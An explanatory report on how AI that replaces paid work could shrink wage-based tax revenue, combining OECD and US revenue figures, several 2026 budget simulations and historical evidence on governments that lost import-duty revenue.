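# How governments have replaced lost tax bases, and what this implies if AI shrinks wage income

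## What a tax base is and how a government can lose one

Taxes pay for most government spending, and in rich countries the largest share of tax revenue comes from people's pay. Governments tax wages through income tax and through payroll taxes, also called social contributions, which they usually reserve for pensions, health care or unemployment benefits. Artificial intelligence that does paid work could reduce the total wages that both taxes fall on. Governments have lost major sources of revenue before, including import duties, liquor taxes, the profits of state enterprises and the income from mines. Some made up the loss within a few years, and others never did.

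A tax base is what a government taxes, such as wages, retail sales, houses or company profits. The rate is the percentage the government takes, or a fixed sum per unit, such as a litre or a bottle. The yield is the money collected, which equals the rate times the base, minus any tax that goes unpaid. A country with wages of 500 billion and a wage tax of 20 percent collects 100 billion if everybody pays, and 80 billion if a fifth of wages go unreported. How close a government gets to the full sum depends on its fiscal capacity, meaning its practical ability to assess and collect taxes, which relies on registers, records, trained staff and compliance.

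Base erosion is a lasting fall in a tax base relative to the size of the economy. It can go on for years without revenue falling, because a government can raise the tax rate while the base shrinks.

### What rich countries live on

The standard figures on tax revenue come from the OECD, an organisation of 38 mostly industrialised countries. Its members collected taxes worth 34.1 percent of GDP on average in 2024, the highest level on record, according to the OECD's *Tax revenue trends 1965-2024* (2025). The share ranged from 18.3 percent in Mexico to 45.2 percent in Denmark. The latest full breakdown by tax is for 2023 and covers all levels of government.

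| Share of total tax revenue, 2023 (percent) | OECD average | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Individual income tax | 23.7 | 40.0 |
| Social contributions | 25.5 | 23.5 |
| Corporate income tax | 11.9 | 8.6 |
| Value-added tax | 20.5 | 0.0 |
| Other consumption taxes | 10.8 | 16.6 |
| Property taxes | 5.1 | 11.3 |
| Everything else | 2.6 | 0.1 |

A value-added tax (VAT) is a consumption tax that governments collect at each stage of production, with credit for the tax paid at earlier stages. The United States is the only OECD member without one. Its states charge retail sales taxes instead. Consumption taxes of all kinds bring in about a sixth of American tax revenue, compared with nearly a third in the average member country.

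The income-tax line in the table combines several kinds of income. The OECD (2025) published a split for 29 countries, which on average collected 8.6 percent of GDP in individual income tax. Of that, 6.0 points came from employees' pay, 1.2 from pensions and benefits, 0.9 from self-employment and 0.5 from capital, such as dividends, interest and rent. So about 70 percent of income tax in these countries comes from employees' pay. If that proportion holds for the whole OECD, which is only roughly true, social contributions and income tax on pay together make up about 42 percent of all tax revenue, or about 14 percent of GDP.

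The mix of taxes has changed before. In 1975 OECD governments drew 17.7 percent of their tax revenue from taxes on particular goods, mostly excises (taxes on single products such as tobacco, alcohol and motor fuel). By 2023 that share had fallen to 8.1 percent, while general consumption taxes, chiefly VAT, had grown from 13.3 percent of revenue in the mid-1970s to 21.1 percent. Social contributions nearly doubled as a share of GDP between 1965 and 2023, from 4.5 to 8.8 percent. Part of the change may come from countries with different tax systems joining the OECD. The change also took decades, and total revenue grew by nearly nine points of GDP between 1965 and 2023.

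### How much American revenue comes from work

Estimates of labour's part in US federal revenue range from two-thirds to 84 percent. The range comes from what people choose to count.

The U.S. federal government took in $5,235 billion in fiscal 2025, according to *The Budget and Economic Outlook* (2026) from the Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which prepares budget forecasts for Congress. Individual income tax brought in $2,656 billion, or 51 percent, and payroll taxes brought in $1,748 billion, or 33 percent. Corporate income tax made up 9 percent and customs duties 4 percent.

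In *Federal Revenue When AI Replaces Labor*, a study for the research institute RAND, Price and Suresh (2026) calculate that individual income and payroll taxes together made up 84 percent of federal revenue in 2024, and describe both as taxes on labour income. The sum is right, but the description is too broad, because Americans also pay individual income tax on dividends, capital gains, interest and the profits of unincorporated businesses. If AI moved income from workers to shareholders, revenue from that part of the tax would grow.

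In *The future of tax policy*, a Brookings article, the economists Korinek and Lockwood (2026) attribute about a fifth of individual income tax to business and investment income. Excluding it lowers labour's share of federal revenue to about three-quarters. That share still includes tax on retirement income, which would not disappear if people lost their jobs. But it also excludes all business income, some of which is pay for work. For example, the profit of a dentist who owns her practice is mostly pay for her work.

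The two-thirds figure is based on how taxes are collected. According to CBO's *Monthly Budget Review* (2026), taxes withheld at source, mostly by employers from pay, came to about $2.5 trillion of the $3.7 trillion that the government collected in the first eight months of fiscal 2026, or 69 percent. This count misses taxes that self-employed people pay directly, but it has the advantage of not depending on how the Treasury divides withheld money between income tax and payroll tax. The Treasury estimates that split and corrects it later, as CBO's *Monthly Budget Review* (2025) explains. In 2024 the correction moved $34 billion from one category to the other.

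Three-quarters is probably the best single estimate for the long run, and 84 percent is best treated as an upper limit. None of the counts includes the sales taxes workers pay when they spend their wages, so they all understate how much total public revenue depends on wages.

### What happens to revenue when labour's share falls

The labour share is the part of a country's income that goes to workers as wages and benefits. The rest is the capital share. Tax revenue as a fraction of national income is then

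revenue ÷ income = (labour tax rate × labour share) + (capital tax rate × capital share) + (consumption tax rate × consumption ÷ income)

The labour tax rate here is the implicit tax rate on labour, an average over the whole economy. It is the sum of income tax on employees' pay and social contributions, divided by total employee compensation.

A hypothetical country taxes labour income at 35 percent and capital income at 20 percent. Ignoring consumption taxes, if labour's share of national income is 60 percent, the government collects 21 percent of national income from labour and 8 percent from capital, or 29 percent in all. If the labour share falls to 50 percent, it collects 17.5 percent from labour and 10 percent from capital, or 27.5 percent in all. The economy would then have to grow by about 5.5 percent (29 divided by 27.5) for the government to collect the same amount as before.

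The 35 percent is realistic. Taxes on a single worker with an average wage and no children came to 35.1 percent of employment costs across the OECD in 2025, according to The Irish Times' *Taxes on wages hit 10-year high across OECD countries* (2026). The 20 percent and the ten-point fall were chosen to make the arithmetic easy.

The loss equals the gap between the two rates times the fall in the labour share, which here is 15 percent of 10 points, or 1.5 points. If the government taxed both kinds of income alike, the split between them would not affect revenue. A smaller change is enough to break even, since raising the capital rate from 20 to 23 percent in the example restores the lost revenue. Steady consumption taxes also make the loss proportionally smaller. If they bring in a further 7 percent of income, close to what VAT yields on average, revenue falls from 36 to 34.5, and the growth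 needed to make up the loss drops to about 4.3 percent.

This is manageable if, as the identity assumes, every unit of income that leaves wages becomes profit the government can tax. *When AI Grows the Economy but Shrinks the Tax Base*, by Ieong, Saputra and colleagues, describes two ways this assumption can fail. Profits may go to companies based abroad, which for most countries is where the leading AI developers are. Some of the gain may also reach households as lower prices or free services, which are not taxed as income. If half of the ten points go untaxed in one of these ways, revenue falls to 26.5 percent and the growth needed rises to more than 9 percent.

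A constant labour tax rate is also a simplification. Income tax is progressive and high earners pay a large part of it, so the revenue lost depends on whose wages disappear. Price and Suresh expect that replacing well-paid office jobs would cost the federal government revenue far out of proportion to the number of jobs.

Whether the labour share will fall this far is in dispute. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF 2026), a Washington think tank, calls the worry overstated. It argues that the tax base would erode only if labour's share fell dramatically and stayed low for many years. It considers this highly unlikely because it expects most displaced workers to move into new occupations, as they did in earlier waves of technical change. The arithmetic supports the claim that a small fall would do little harm, since a drop of two or three points reduces revenue only slightly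 and ordinary growth covers the loss. But the prediction that workers will find new occupations relies on the record of machines that took over some tasks and left people better at others. That record is a weaker guide to systems that can do most of the new tasks too.

Revenue figures up to 2024 do not show a shrinking wage base. The OECD (2025) attributes that year's record revenue to labour taxes. Between 2011 and 2023, income tax on employees' pay rose as a share of GDP in 18 of the 29 countries with data, although it fell as a share of all income tax in 19 of the 29. But governments had also raised effective tax rates on labour, so strong revenue does not prove that the wage base is healthy.

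### Five ways to lose a base

Sometimes a government loses a tax base through a legal decision to stop taxing it, even though the goods are still imported and sold. In February 2026, CBO projected US customs duties of $418 billion for the fiscal year. The government ended the year with about $173 billion, after a Supreme Court ruling negated a large part of President Trump's tariffs and led to $145 billion of refunds, according to BNN Bloomberg's *U.S. fiscal 2026 budget deficit rises to US$1.99 trillion* (2026). Total federal receipts still rose by 3 percent, to a record $5.40 trillion, as customs duties were too small a share of the total for their loss to prevent an increase.

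In a slump, the tax base shrinks with the economy even though the law stays the same, as happened when property values fell in the 1930s. Most of the base returns when the economy recovers, so a slump is not base erosion in the strict sense. But it can force a government to adopt new taxes that remain after the recovery.

A third danger is that the institutions that collect revenue collapse. Under central planning, the Soviet state took its revenue largely from enterprises it owned, through accounts it controlled. When planning ended, the factories and their customers were still there, but this means of collecting revenue was gone, and the successor states had few officials who knew how to assess a private firm.

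Running out of a natural resource differs from other ways of losing a tax base because the income itself ends. Once a country has dug up its phosphate or pumped out its oil, no tax rate can raise revenue from it. But geologists can often predict this decades ahead, which gives the government time to put money into a sovereign wealth fund, a state-owned investment fund whose returns can help pay for public spending.

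Finally, a new technology can replace the thing that a government taxes. Drivers who switch to electric cars use the roads as much as before but stop paying motor-fuel tax. People still want and pay for the service, but in a form the old tax does not cover.

AI that did paid work would belong in this category. The work would still be done and would still have value, so a government would have something to tax, unlike when a mine is exhausted. It would also still have working tax offices, unlike the Soviet successor states. However, the comparison with motor fuel fails in three ways.

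All excises together, including those on motor fuel, bring in 5.8 percent of OECD tax revenue, while taxes on employees' pay bring in around 42 percent. Some past governments lost a larger share of their budgets than that, but most of those budgets were much smaller relative to the economy.

Another difference is that losing wage income can increase the need for public spending. A driver who switches to an electric car does not need income support as a result, but a worker who loses their wages may. Korinek and Lockwood expect the cost of transfers and retraining to rise just as revenue from wages falls, as do Ieong and colleagues. In this respect AI displacement would resemble a slump, except that a recovery might not follow.

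The last is collection. Employers withhold tax before workers receive the money, which makes wages about the easiest income to tax. Capital income is harder to tax because owners can often choose when and where it appears. Korinek and Lockwood sketch a later stage, which they call hypothetical, in which AI systems run companies by themselves, reinvest most of the surplus and show little taxable profit. The tax office would then have trouble finding the value these companies create.

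### Two yardsticks

Two measures are enough to compare cases as different as liquor taxes and oil royalties. The replacement ratio is new revenue from other sources divided by the revenue lost. The recovery time is the number of years until total tax revenue, as a share of GDP, returns to its level before the loss.

The illustrative country lost 3.5 points of national income in labour taxes and gained 2 points in capital taxes without changing policy, so its replacement ratio is 2 ÷ 3.5, or 0.57. If a new tax yields the missing 1.5 points from the sixth year on, the ratio reaches 1 and the recovery time is six years. If instead its economy grows by 5.5 percent, the country collects as much money as before, but tax revenue stays at 27.5 percent of national income, so it has not recovered by this measure. This stricter test makes sense because much public spending, such as the pay of teachers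 and nurses, tends to rise with the economy.

Both measures can be misleading. Historians seldom know how much of the "new" revenue a government would have collected anyway, so a replacement ratio from an old case is an estimate. Tax revenue as a share of GDP can change because GDP changes. OECD figures show that Ireland's share fell from 27.7 percent in 2010 to 21.7 percent in 2024, largely because of an exceptional rise in GDP in 2015. The error is more dangerous when an economy is collapsing, because the share can climb back to its old level while the government collects less money every year.

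Neither measure accounts for government spending. A government that replaced every dollar of lost wage tax would score 1, but it would still run short of money if the people who used to earn those wages now needed its support.

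## Budget simulations of AI replacing paid work

Economists who have modeled AI's effect on government budgets disagree about whether it would improve or worsen them. In some American scenarios, faster growth lowers federal debt by about half of GDP over 30 years. In the main European scenario, the deficit widens even though output grows by 12 percent. The results depend mostly on who receives the income that used to be wages, how heavily governments tax it, and whether public spending grows as fast as the economy.

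### Who receives the lost wages

In the RAND scenarios, Price and Suresh varied whether displaced workers find new jobs and whether the owners of AI charge monopoly prices or sell it at about the cost of running it. They examined all four combinations for a hypothetical economy in which AI has displaced all human labour, and for a transition in which it has displaced 10 percent of the workforce.

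If the displaced workers find no new jobs and a few companies control AI, most of the lost wages become company profits. Price and Suresh calculate that corporate tax rates would have to roughly double to match the rates on labour. So a dollar that moves from wages to profits brings in about half the tax it used to, a replacement ratio of about 0.5. As a rough estimate, if taxes on work supply three-quarters of federal revenue, full displacement would cut that revenue by more than a third. Displacing 10 percent of workers, all on average pay, would cut it by nearly 4 percent, or about $200 billion a year at the 2025 level.

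If anyone can buy capable AI at cost, the savings reach customers as lower prices and leave little profit to tax. Price and Suresh also expect cheap AI to undercut many existing firms, so corporate tax receipts would fall along with wage taxes. By the same arithmetic, the 10 percent case would cost the government about $400 billion a year or more. Federal debt is fixed in dollars, so it also becomes harder to service when prices and incomes fall.

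Both losses shrink if displaced workers find new jobs at similar pay, because most of the wage base then comes back. Taxes on monopoly profits would then presumably add to total revenue instead of replacing part of what was lost, while cheap AI would add little. Even so, Price and Suresh estimate that the shock to the budget would be about as large as that of a recession.

The arithmetic above assumes average pay, which probably understates the losses. *If AI Takes the Jobs, Who Will Pay the Taxes?* (Wenger 2026), a later RAND brief on the same scenarios, cites an estimate that AI could displace 10 to 15 percent of the hours Americans work over the next 15 years. Highly paid people such as lawyers, analysts, software developers and financial professionals would lose the most. But that pace is at most 1 percent of hours a year, so ordinary growth in pay could offset the loss in dollars, though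 not as a share of GDP.

John Iselin and Ryan Nunn of the Budget Lab at Yale University modelled a milder case in July 2026, in which AI speeds up growth and shifts income toward capital by 2030. In their rapid-growth scenario, federal revenue in 2030 is up to $216 billion, or 3.3 percent, above CBO's baseline, according to TaxProf Blog's *How Potential AI Futures Would Play Out in the Current Tax System*. The gain would be roughly twice as large if labour and capital kept their 2026 shares of income, so the shift toward capital cancels about half of the revenue gain that faster growth would otherwise bring.

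The loss comes from the gap between tax rates on wages and on capital income. The top federal income tax rate on wages is 37 percent, according to Axios' *Don't count on AI to fix America's deficit problem* (2026), while the corporate rate is 21 percent and the top rate on long-term capital gains is 23.8 percent. Owners also hold much of their capital in tax-protected forms such as retirement accounts.

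In the rapid scenario, GDP grows by 3.3 percent a year, but the added revenue equals only about a tenth of the $2.2 trillion deficit that CBO projects for 2030. The slow scenario changes revenue very little. In the rapid scenario, revenue probably also falls as a share of GDP. It is only 3.3 percent above the baseline, but the gain would double to 6 or 7 percent if labor and capital kept constant shares of income. Revenue should then grow roughly in line with the economy, which suggests that GDP is also about 6 or 7 percent above the baseline.

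### Federal debt and the growth of spending

Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner (2026), in *How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?*, simulate federal debt over 30 years. They start from CBO's projection, in which debt rises from 101 percent of GDP in 2026 to 175 percent in 2056. Their scenarios add faster growth in total factor productivity (output per unit of labour and capital combined) and leave tax and benefit law unchanged. They do not assign probabilities to the scenarios.

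| Scenario | Extra productivity growth, points a year | Fall in number of workers, percent | Debt after 30 years, percent of GDP | Change from CBO's projection, points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone gains in proportion to income | 0.5 | 0 | 136 | −39 |
| Only the richest fifth gain | 0.5 | 0 | 126 | −49 |
| Only the richest fifth gain, and some workers lose their jobs | 0.5 | 2 | 126 | −49 |
| Only capital owners in the richest fifth gain | 1.0 | 6 | 126 | −49 |
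| Variant: the richest fifth gain through both wages and capital | 1.0 | 6 | 81 | −94 |

Growth lowers debt in these scenarios mainly because federal spending grows more slowly than GDP. When everyone gains in proportion, lower spending relative to GDP accounts for 30 of the 39 points, and higher revenue for only 2. After people retire, their Social Security pensions rise with prices, not wages. Fewer people have incomes low enough for Medicaid, the public health insurance programme. Spending that Congress sets each year, on areas such as defence, education and transport, stood at 6.1 percent of GDP in 2025 and shrinks to 4.5 percent by 2056.

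Dynan and colleagues suspect that part of this improvement is illusory. Federal revenue has shown no trend as a share of GDP for six decades, and defence spending has shown none for three. If Congress continues this pattern, it will use much of the gain to raise programme spending as the economy grows or to cut taxes.

Debt falls further when only the richest fifth gain, because those households pay 25.9 percent of their income in federal tax, compared with 20.6 percent for all households. When all the gains go to capital, extra growth is twice as large but debt ends up no lower, because Dynan and colleagues assume a tax rate of only 15 percent on this capital income. They average about 10 percent on new investments that just cover their cost of funding and 28 percent on existing assets and exceptional profits to get 19 percent, then subtract 4 points for evasion. If wages at the top shared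 in the gains, the same growth would lower debt by 94 points instead of 49. Directing the gains to capital therefore eliminates about half of the possible debt reduction, much as Iselin and Nunn found for 2030.

Dynan and colleagues' estimate for the capital scenario is probably too favourable. They apply the 15 percent rate only to the additional income and do not count the tax lost when capital replaces the wages of people who lose their jobs. They think this amount may be small if those people are mostly low-paid, but Wenger expects the highly paid to lose the most.

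They also leave out the extra benefits that people without work would claim, which could be very large if Congress chose a generous programme. Dynan and colleagues calculate that paying each person $15,000 a year would cost more than $5 trillion, nearly as much as all federal spending apart from defence and interest.

*Can AI restore fiscal sustainability in the US*, a Brookings working paper, adds effects specific to AI over a ten-year horizon, including lower mortality, changes in how many people work, and higher defence spending. The assumed growth rate of GDP still has by far the largest effect on projected deficits. Economists disagree widely about how much growth AI will bring, so this dependence limits confidence in all the American results.

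### Public services that keep pace with the economy

Whether spending keeps pace is also the main question in Europe. Bastani, Graetz and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Automation, and Fiscal Pressure*, modelled the European Union with two sectors: a market sector, and public services such as health care and education that governments fund from taxes. Each sector carries out a range of tasks, and AI increases the number that capital can do in place of people. In 2023 employees received 46 percent of value added in the market sector and 78 percent in public services. (Value added is output minus the inputs that producers buy from others.)

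In their benchmark scenario, capital takes over a further 5 percentage points of tasks in the market sector and 2.5 points in public services. Each newly automated task initially costs 20 percent less than before. Companies can rent as much capital as they want at a fixed price, everybody who loses a task finds other work, and tax rates stay the same. With the EU's average tax rates, the effect on the deficit is

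change in deficit = (1.196 × change in public services' share) − (0.174 × change in labour's share)

where everything is a percentage of value added. The 0.174 is the gap between the average tax rates on labour (37.0 percent) and capital (19.6 percent). The 1.196 is 1 plus the consumption tax rate, because money that moves from private consumption to public services costs the government the spending and also the consumption tax it used to collect.

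Bastani and colleagues mainly consider the case in which governments provide as many services as households would choose if they paid the cost themselves. Output then grows by 12 percent and the deficit rises by 0.87 points. Labour's share falls by about 4.5 points, and multiplying that by 0.174 gives a loss of 0.79 points. The rest of the increase in the deficit comes from Baumol's cost disease, the tendency of labour-intensive services to become relatively more expensive as wages rise across the economy. Wages rise by 2.8 percent and the unit cost of public services by 1.5 percent.

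Tax receipts rise too, but more slowly than the economy. Capital income grows by 23 percent and labour income by only 2.8 percent, so most of the new income is capital income, which governments tax lightly. Spending on services grows slightly faster than the economy.

The deficit falls by 1.54 points if governments provide the same number of school places and hospital treatments as before. Output grows by 14 percent, so the cost of these services falls by about 2 points of value added, which improves the budget by 2.45 points. That outweighs a tax-base loss of 0.91 points, which is larger than in the other case because more of the economy is in the market sector, where labour's share is lower. But private consumption grows by 17 percent while public services do not grow, and voters might not accept that for long. Services can grow by up to 7.3 percent without widening the deficit, which is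 less than the 11.3 percent that households would want.

The owners of the new capital matter as much as the services, as do the rules on who taxes them.

| Benchmark scenario: change in deficit, points of value added | Services follow demand | Services stay fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Residents own all capital | +0.87 | −1.54 |
| The amount of capital cannot grow | +0.47 | −0.34 |
| Foreigners own the new capital, taxed where the owners live | +2.9 | +2.9 |
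| Foreigners own the new capital, taxed where companies use it | +0.8 | +0.2 |

When foreigners own all the capital that automation adds, its income goes abroad and is not spent in European shops, so European governments lose the consumption tax on it. They also lose the capital tax if owners pay that in their home country. Residents' income grows only through wages, so demand for services barely rises and the rule governments follow makes little difference. Taxing the income where companies use the capital recovers most of the lost revenue. Europe relies heavily on foreign AI companies, so these rows are more relevant to it than to the United States.

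With a fixed stock of capital, wages fall by 9 to 10 percent instead of rising, because displaced workers compete for the remaining tasks. Lower wages reduce the cost of public services, and all the effects shrink. This scenario best represents the short run, before companies have had time to build more data centres and machines.

Automating public services faster does not reduce the deficit if provision of those services grows with demand. Raising their automation from zero to 5 points, the same as in the market sector, increases the deficit effect from 0.83 to 0.92 points. The extra automation raises output, and demand for services grows with the economy, but all the added income goes to capital.

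Under demand-led provision, the increase in the deficit ranges across the 27 member states from 0.41 points in Luxembourg to 1.43 in Slovakia. The increase is mostly larger where the gap between labour and capital tax rates is wider. That gap is about 7 points in Luxembourg and 29 in Slovakia. The EU-wide increase of 0.87 points is about two-thirds of what the European Commission expects ageing to add to public spending between 2022 and 2070.

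How governments adjust pensions and other cash benefits could reverse these results. The main calculation assumes that benefits grow in line with the economy. In the benchmark scenario, spending on them would fall by about 2.0 points of value added if governments raised them only with prices, and by 1.5 points if governments tied them to wages. Either saving would more than cover the 0.87-point shortfall, but pensioners' incomes would fall behind everyone else's, as those of retired Americans do in the projections of Dynan and colleagues. Unemployment would widen the shortfall, and Bastani and colleagues acknowledge that assuming full employment probably makes their estimates too low.

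### Whether the labour share will fall far enough to matter

ITIF's *AI Is Not Going to Reduce Labor's Share of Income* calculates how far labour's share of income would have to fall to reduce federal revenue. It starts with a labour share of 57 percent and tax revenue of $4.7 trillion, which a year of normal growth would raise to $4.9 trillion. For revenue to drop below its starting level, labour's share would have to fall to about 52 percent within the first year, 47 percent by the second or 21 percent by the tenth. The calculation leaves out extra tax on the profits that would replace wages, so it overstates how easily revenue would fall. Labour's actual share has fallen by an average of only 0.1 percent a year over the past 73 years.

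The history mostly supports ITIF. Labour's share of American income has largely stayed between 57 and 64 percent since the 1950s, through the spread of computers and the internet, though in 2023 it was at the bottom of that range. Bastani and colleagues cite an estimate that labour's share of corporate income worldwide fell by about 5 points between 1975 and 2012. In the EU, employees received 51.9 percent of value added in 2023, but this measure counts all self-employed earnings as capital income, so it is not comparable with the American one. All these figures predate AI agents that can do long stretches of office work.

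ITIF's threshold is also wrong for a government whose costs rise with the economy. Revenue that grows from $4.7 trillion to $4.9 trillion in a year is growing by about 4 percent, a rate that must include inflation. If GDP grew at that rate for ten years, it would be about 50 percent larger. If revenue were still $4.7 trillion, it would be a third smaller relative to GDP, and only then would ITIF say that the tax base had begun to erode. In the European benchmark, the deficit widens even though tax receipts never fall.

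The size of the fall is less certain. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), written for the Anthropic Institute, part of the AI company Anthropic, models three paths to 2030. With modest change, AI adds less than half a percentage point to GDP growth and a tenth of a point to unemployment. With extreme change, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work, nearly one in five cognitive workers is unemployed, and labour's share of income falls from 60 to 45 percent within a few years, a drop about as large as the one ITIF considers implausible. The median American in the paper's survey expected an outcome between these two, with GDP 8 percent higher by 2030 and cognitive employment 4 percent lower.

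Even the extreme path would barely reduce revenue in dollars. With labour taxed at 17 percent, ITIF's average rate, a 15-point fall in labour's share would cost about 2.6 percent of GDP, or roughly 15 percent of federal revenue. GDP is growing 15 percent a year by the end of that path, so little more than a year of growth would make up the loss. ITIF is therefore probably right that tax revenue will not collapse, though it would be about 15 percent smaller relative to GDP.

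### How governments would respond

None of these studies can predict what a legislature would do. Iselin and Nunn apply current tax law to a different economy, and Dynan and colleagues do the same with current benefit law. Bastani and colleagues list ways to close the gap (a smaller share for public services, higher taxes or user fees) but say they do not forecast which of them governments would choose.

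Assuming that governments respond does not solve the problem either, because taxpayers respond too. Price and Suresh's finding that corporate rates would have to double is a good measure of the gap between the two tax rates, but it would be too optimistic as a revenue forecast because companies can move profits. Price and Suresh themselves want the government to stop firms from shifting intellectual property to foreign subsidiaries. Dynan and colleagues expect higher taxes on capital to reduce saving and investment, and to raise less revenue when capital can leave the country. Taxes could also slow automation, which the European model takes as given.

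Because the effects are so uncertain, Dynan and colleagues favour measures that would be useful in several scenarios. One is a small, modernised version of Trade Adjustment Assistance, a federal programme created in 1962 for workers who lost their jobs to imports. It offered training and longer unemployment benefits. Workers aged 50 and over could also get wage insurance, which paid half the difference between their old wage and a lower new one for up to two years. Dynan and colleagues cite evidence that the wage insurance substantially raised employment and earnings in the short run. Congress let the programme lapse, and workers laid off after June 2022 cannot join it.

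Their other main suggestion is that the government start buying modest amounts of shares through a sovereign wealth fund. Congress could also write triggers into law that would start help for displaced workers if unemployment stayed above a set level, and start share purchases if capital's share of income stayed above its own threshold. They worry that waiting for clear evidence could close off some options, because the people who gained most from AI would by then have more political power to resist. Much of the policy debate about Chinese imports in the 2000s came only after the damage to workers and towns was entrenched.

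Delaying a replacement tax also adds directly to government debt. If the deficit widened at once by 0.87 points of value added and a government took ten years to pass and collect the new tax, the delay would add nearly 9 points to its debt before interest. The European model leaves this out because it compares the economy before and after automation without modelling the years between.

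## Cross-country statistics on lost import duties

Economists have counted about a hundred cases since the 1840s in which a government lost much of its revenue from import duties. Rich countries replaced the money. Middle-income countries usually did too, although about a third had not done so within ten years. Nearly half of low-income countries had not replaced it after twenty years. Governments mostly lost this revenue by cutting their own tariffs, because they wanted freer trade or because lenders and trading partners pressed them to.

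### Counting the cases

In *Tax Revenues and the Fiscal Cost of Trade Liberalization, 1792-2006*, Cagé and Gadenne (2018) assembled tax records for 130 countries. The US records start in 1792, but only nine countries have data for the nineteenth century. Records for most African and Asian countries begin after independence. The trade taxes recorded are mostly import duties, with a few taxes on exports.

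Cagé and Gadenne measure trade taxes as a share of GDP and smooth out year-to-year fluctuations. They count a decline from a peak in this series to the next low point as an episode if trade taxes fall by at least 1 percentage point of GDP and imports do not fall as a share of GDP. A government has recovered once total tax revenue returns to its share of GDP at the start of the episode.

Cagé and Gadenne (2016) illustrate the method with Guatemala in an earlier version of the study, *Tax Revenues, Development, and the Fiscal Cost of Trade Liberalization, 1792-2006*. Guatemala's trade taxes peaked in 1978 and fell by 2.4 percentage points of GDP over the next six years, as the average tariff fell by 30 percent. Total tax revenue took 23 years to return to its 1978 level.

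Chile, the example in the 2018 version, had two episodes. In 1975 it began replacing its tariffs with a uniform rate of 10 percent, and total revenue had recovered by 1978. It raised tariffs to 35 percent during the crisis of the early 1980s and cut them again from 1985, but total revenue had not recovered from this second episode when the data end in 2006.

The test for recovery is lenient because it assumes that taxes would have stayed at the same share of GDP if the government had kept its duties. That share usually rises as countries grow richer, so Guatemala, which took 23 years to return to its old level, would probably have gained some of that revenue anyway.

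The 2016 version counts 140 episodes, with an average loss of 3.2 percentage points of GDP, or 19 percent of all tax revenue. The 2018 version leaves out falls in revenue that happened while imports were shrinking, because a slump could have caused those. That leaves 99 episodes in 85 countries, with an average loss of 2.9 percentage points of GDP, or 17 percent of all tax revenue. The typical episode lasted 12 years.

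### How many governments recovered

In 52 of the 99 episodes, total revenue did not fall at the start, because other taxes made up for the shrinking duties. Only two of the 67 episodes since 1970 were in rich countries, and neither country lost total revenue. The table covers the episodes in other countries. The counts follow from the percentages Cagé and Gadenne publish, and the rows for 10 and 20 years include only the cases with data for that long.

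| Income level when the episode began | Middle, before 1970 | Middle, since 1970 | Low, before 1970 | Low, since 1970 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Episodes | 21 | 28 | 7 | 37 |
| Total tax revenue fell | 6 | 13 | 4 | 22 |
| No fall, or recovery within 10 years | 16 of 20 | 15 of 23 | 3 of 7 | 19 of 35 |
| No fall, or recovery within 20 years | 17 of 18 | 5 of 5 | 3 of 5 | 11 of 20 |
| No recovery by the end of the data | 2 | 9 | 1 | 12 |

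Since 1970, total revenue has fallen in 46 percent of middle-income episodes and about 60 percent of low-income ones, and about a third of both groups have never recovered. The figures in the 2016 version are slightly higher, at 52 and 62 percent, with 36 percent never recovering.

Governments that did not replace lost import duties at once seldom caught up soon. Of the 30 episodes since 1970 in which a developing country's total revenue fell and at least ten more years of data exist, only six saw revenue recover within ten years. Among all the countries that had not recovered after five years, total revenue was down by an average of 79 percent of the loss in duties, a replacement ratio of about 0.2. In three out of ten of these countries, total revenue had fallen by at least as much as duties, so they had replaced none of the loss.

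"Never recovered" means "not before the data end". This matters a great deal for middle-income countries, because their records cover only 14 years on average after an episode begins, compared with 42 years for episodes before 1970. All five middle-income countries with 20 years of data recovered. Cagé and Gadenne argue that short records do not explain their results, because low-income countries have longer records than middle-income ones and still did worse. Their argument is convincing for low-income countries, where 9 of 20 had not recovered after two decades. For middle-income countries, the evidence points more to slow recovery than to permanent loss.

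The table also weakens one of their main conclusions, that developing countries since 1970 have done worse than today's rich countries did at a similar stage. Most cases before 1970 were in middle-income countries, and most since then have been in low-income ones. Low-income countries recovered within 20 years about as often in both periods, in three of five cases before 1970 and eleven of twenty since. Middle-income countries have recovered more slowly since 1970, but the rest of the difference between the periods comes largely from the mix of countries. There are only five early low-income cases, so this casts doubt on the conclusion but doesn't refute it.

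Duties can also fall for reasons other than trade policy. In the wider set of 140 episodes, Cagé and Gadenne could link nearly 70 percent to a trade agreement, a tariff cut or another documented policy change. Another 11 percent coincided with a fall in trade and 6 percent with an exchange-rate shock, and they found no explanation for 12 episodes. When they kept only the episodes linked to policy, the share of low-income countries since 1970 that never recovered fell from 38 to 25 percent. Some of the worst outcomes therefore probably reflect general economic trouble that reduced revenue from every tax.

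Public spending fell in many of the same countries. In low-income countries since 1970, spending never returned to its earlier share of GDP in 8 of 37 episodes, compared with 12 of 37 for taxes. Aid, borrowing or income from natural resources may have filled some of the gap, but Cagé and Gadenne had no data on these sources.

### What the averages hide

The decade averages show how slowly replacement happened. They cover the 87 countries with data in every decade, grouped by their income in 2006.

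| Percent of GDP | 1970s | 1980s | 1990s | 2000–06 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rich countries: trade taxes | 1.6 | 1.1 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Rich countries: all other taxes | 20.9 | 23.9 | 27.8 | 30.6 |
| Middle-income countries: trade taxes | 4.4 | 3.6 | 2.8 | 2.3 |
| Middle-income countries: all other taxes | 11.9 | 11.8 | 12.3 | 13.4 |
| Low-income countries: trade taxes | 5.9 | 5.3 | 3.9 | 3.4 |
| Low-income countries: all other taxes | 9.7 | 9.8 | 9.8 | 11.5 |

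By the 1990s, low-income countries had lost 2.0 points of GDP in trade taxes and gained 0.1 points from other taxes. Those other taxes began to grow only after 2000, which raised the share of lost revenue they replaced from about 5% to about 70%. Middle-income countries also ended up replacing about 70%.

Rich countries hardly needed to replace lost import duties. Their trade taxes stayed at roughly 1.5 to 2 percent of GDP from the 1860s to the 1970s while their other taxes grew much larger, so duties were already a small share of revenue when governments gave them up. Part of the rise in the table comes from a change of data source, which probably added social contributions, but other taxes clearly rose.

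Grouping countries by their income at the end of the period makes the poorer groups look worse than they were because, as the IMF points out, the most successful countries will have moved up to a richer group. The episode counts do not have this problem, since Cagé and Gadenne group countries by income at the start.

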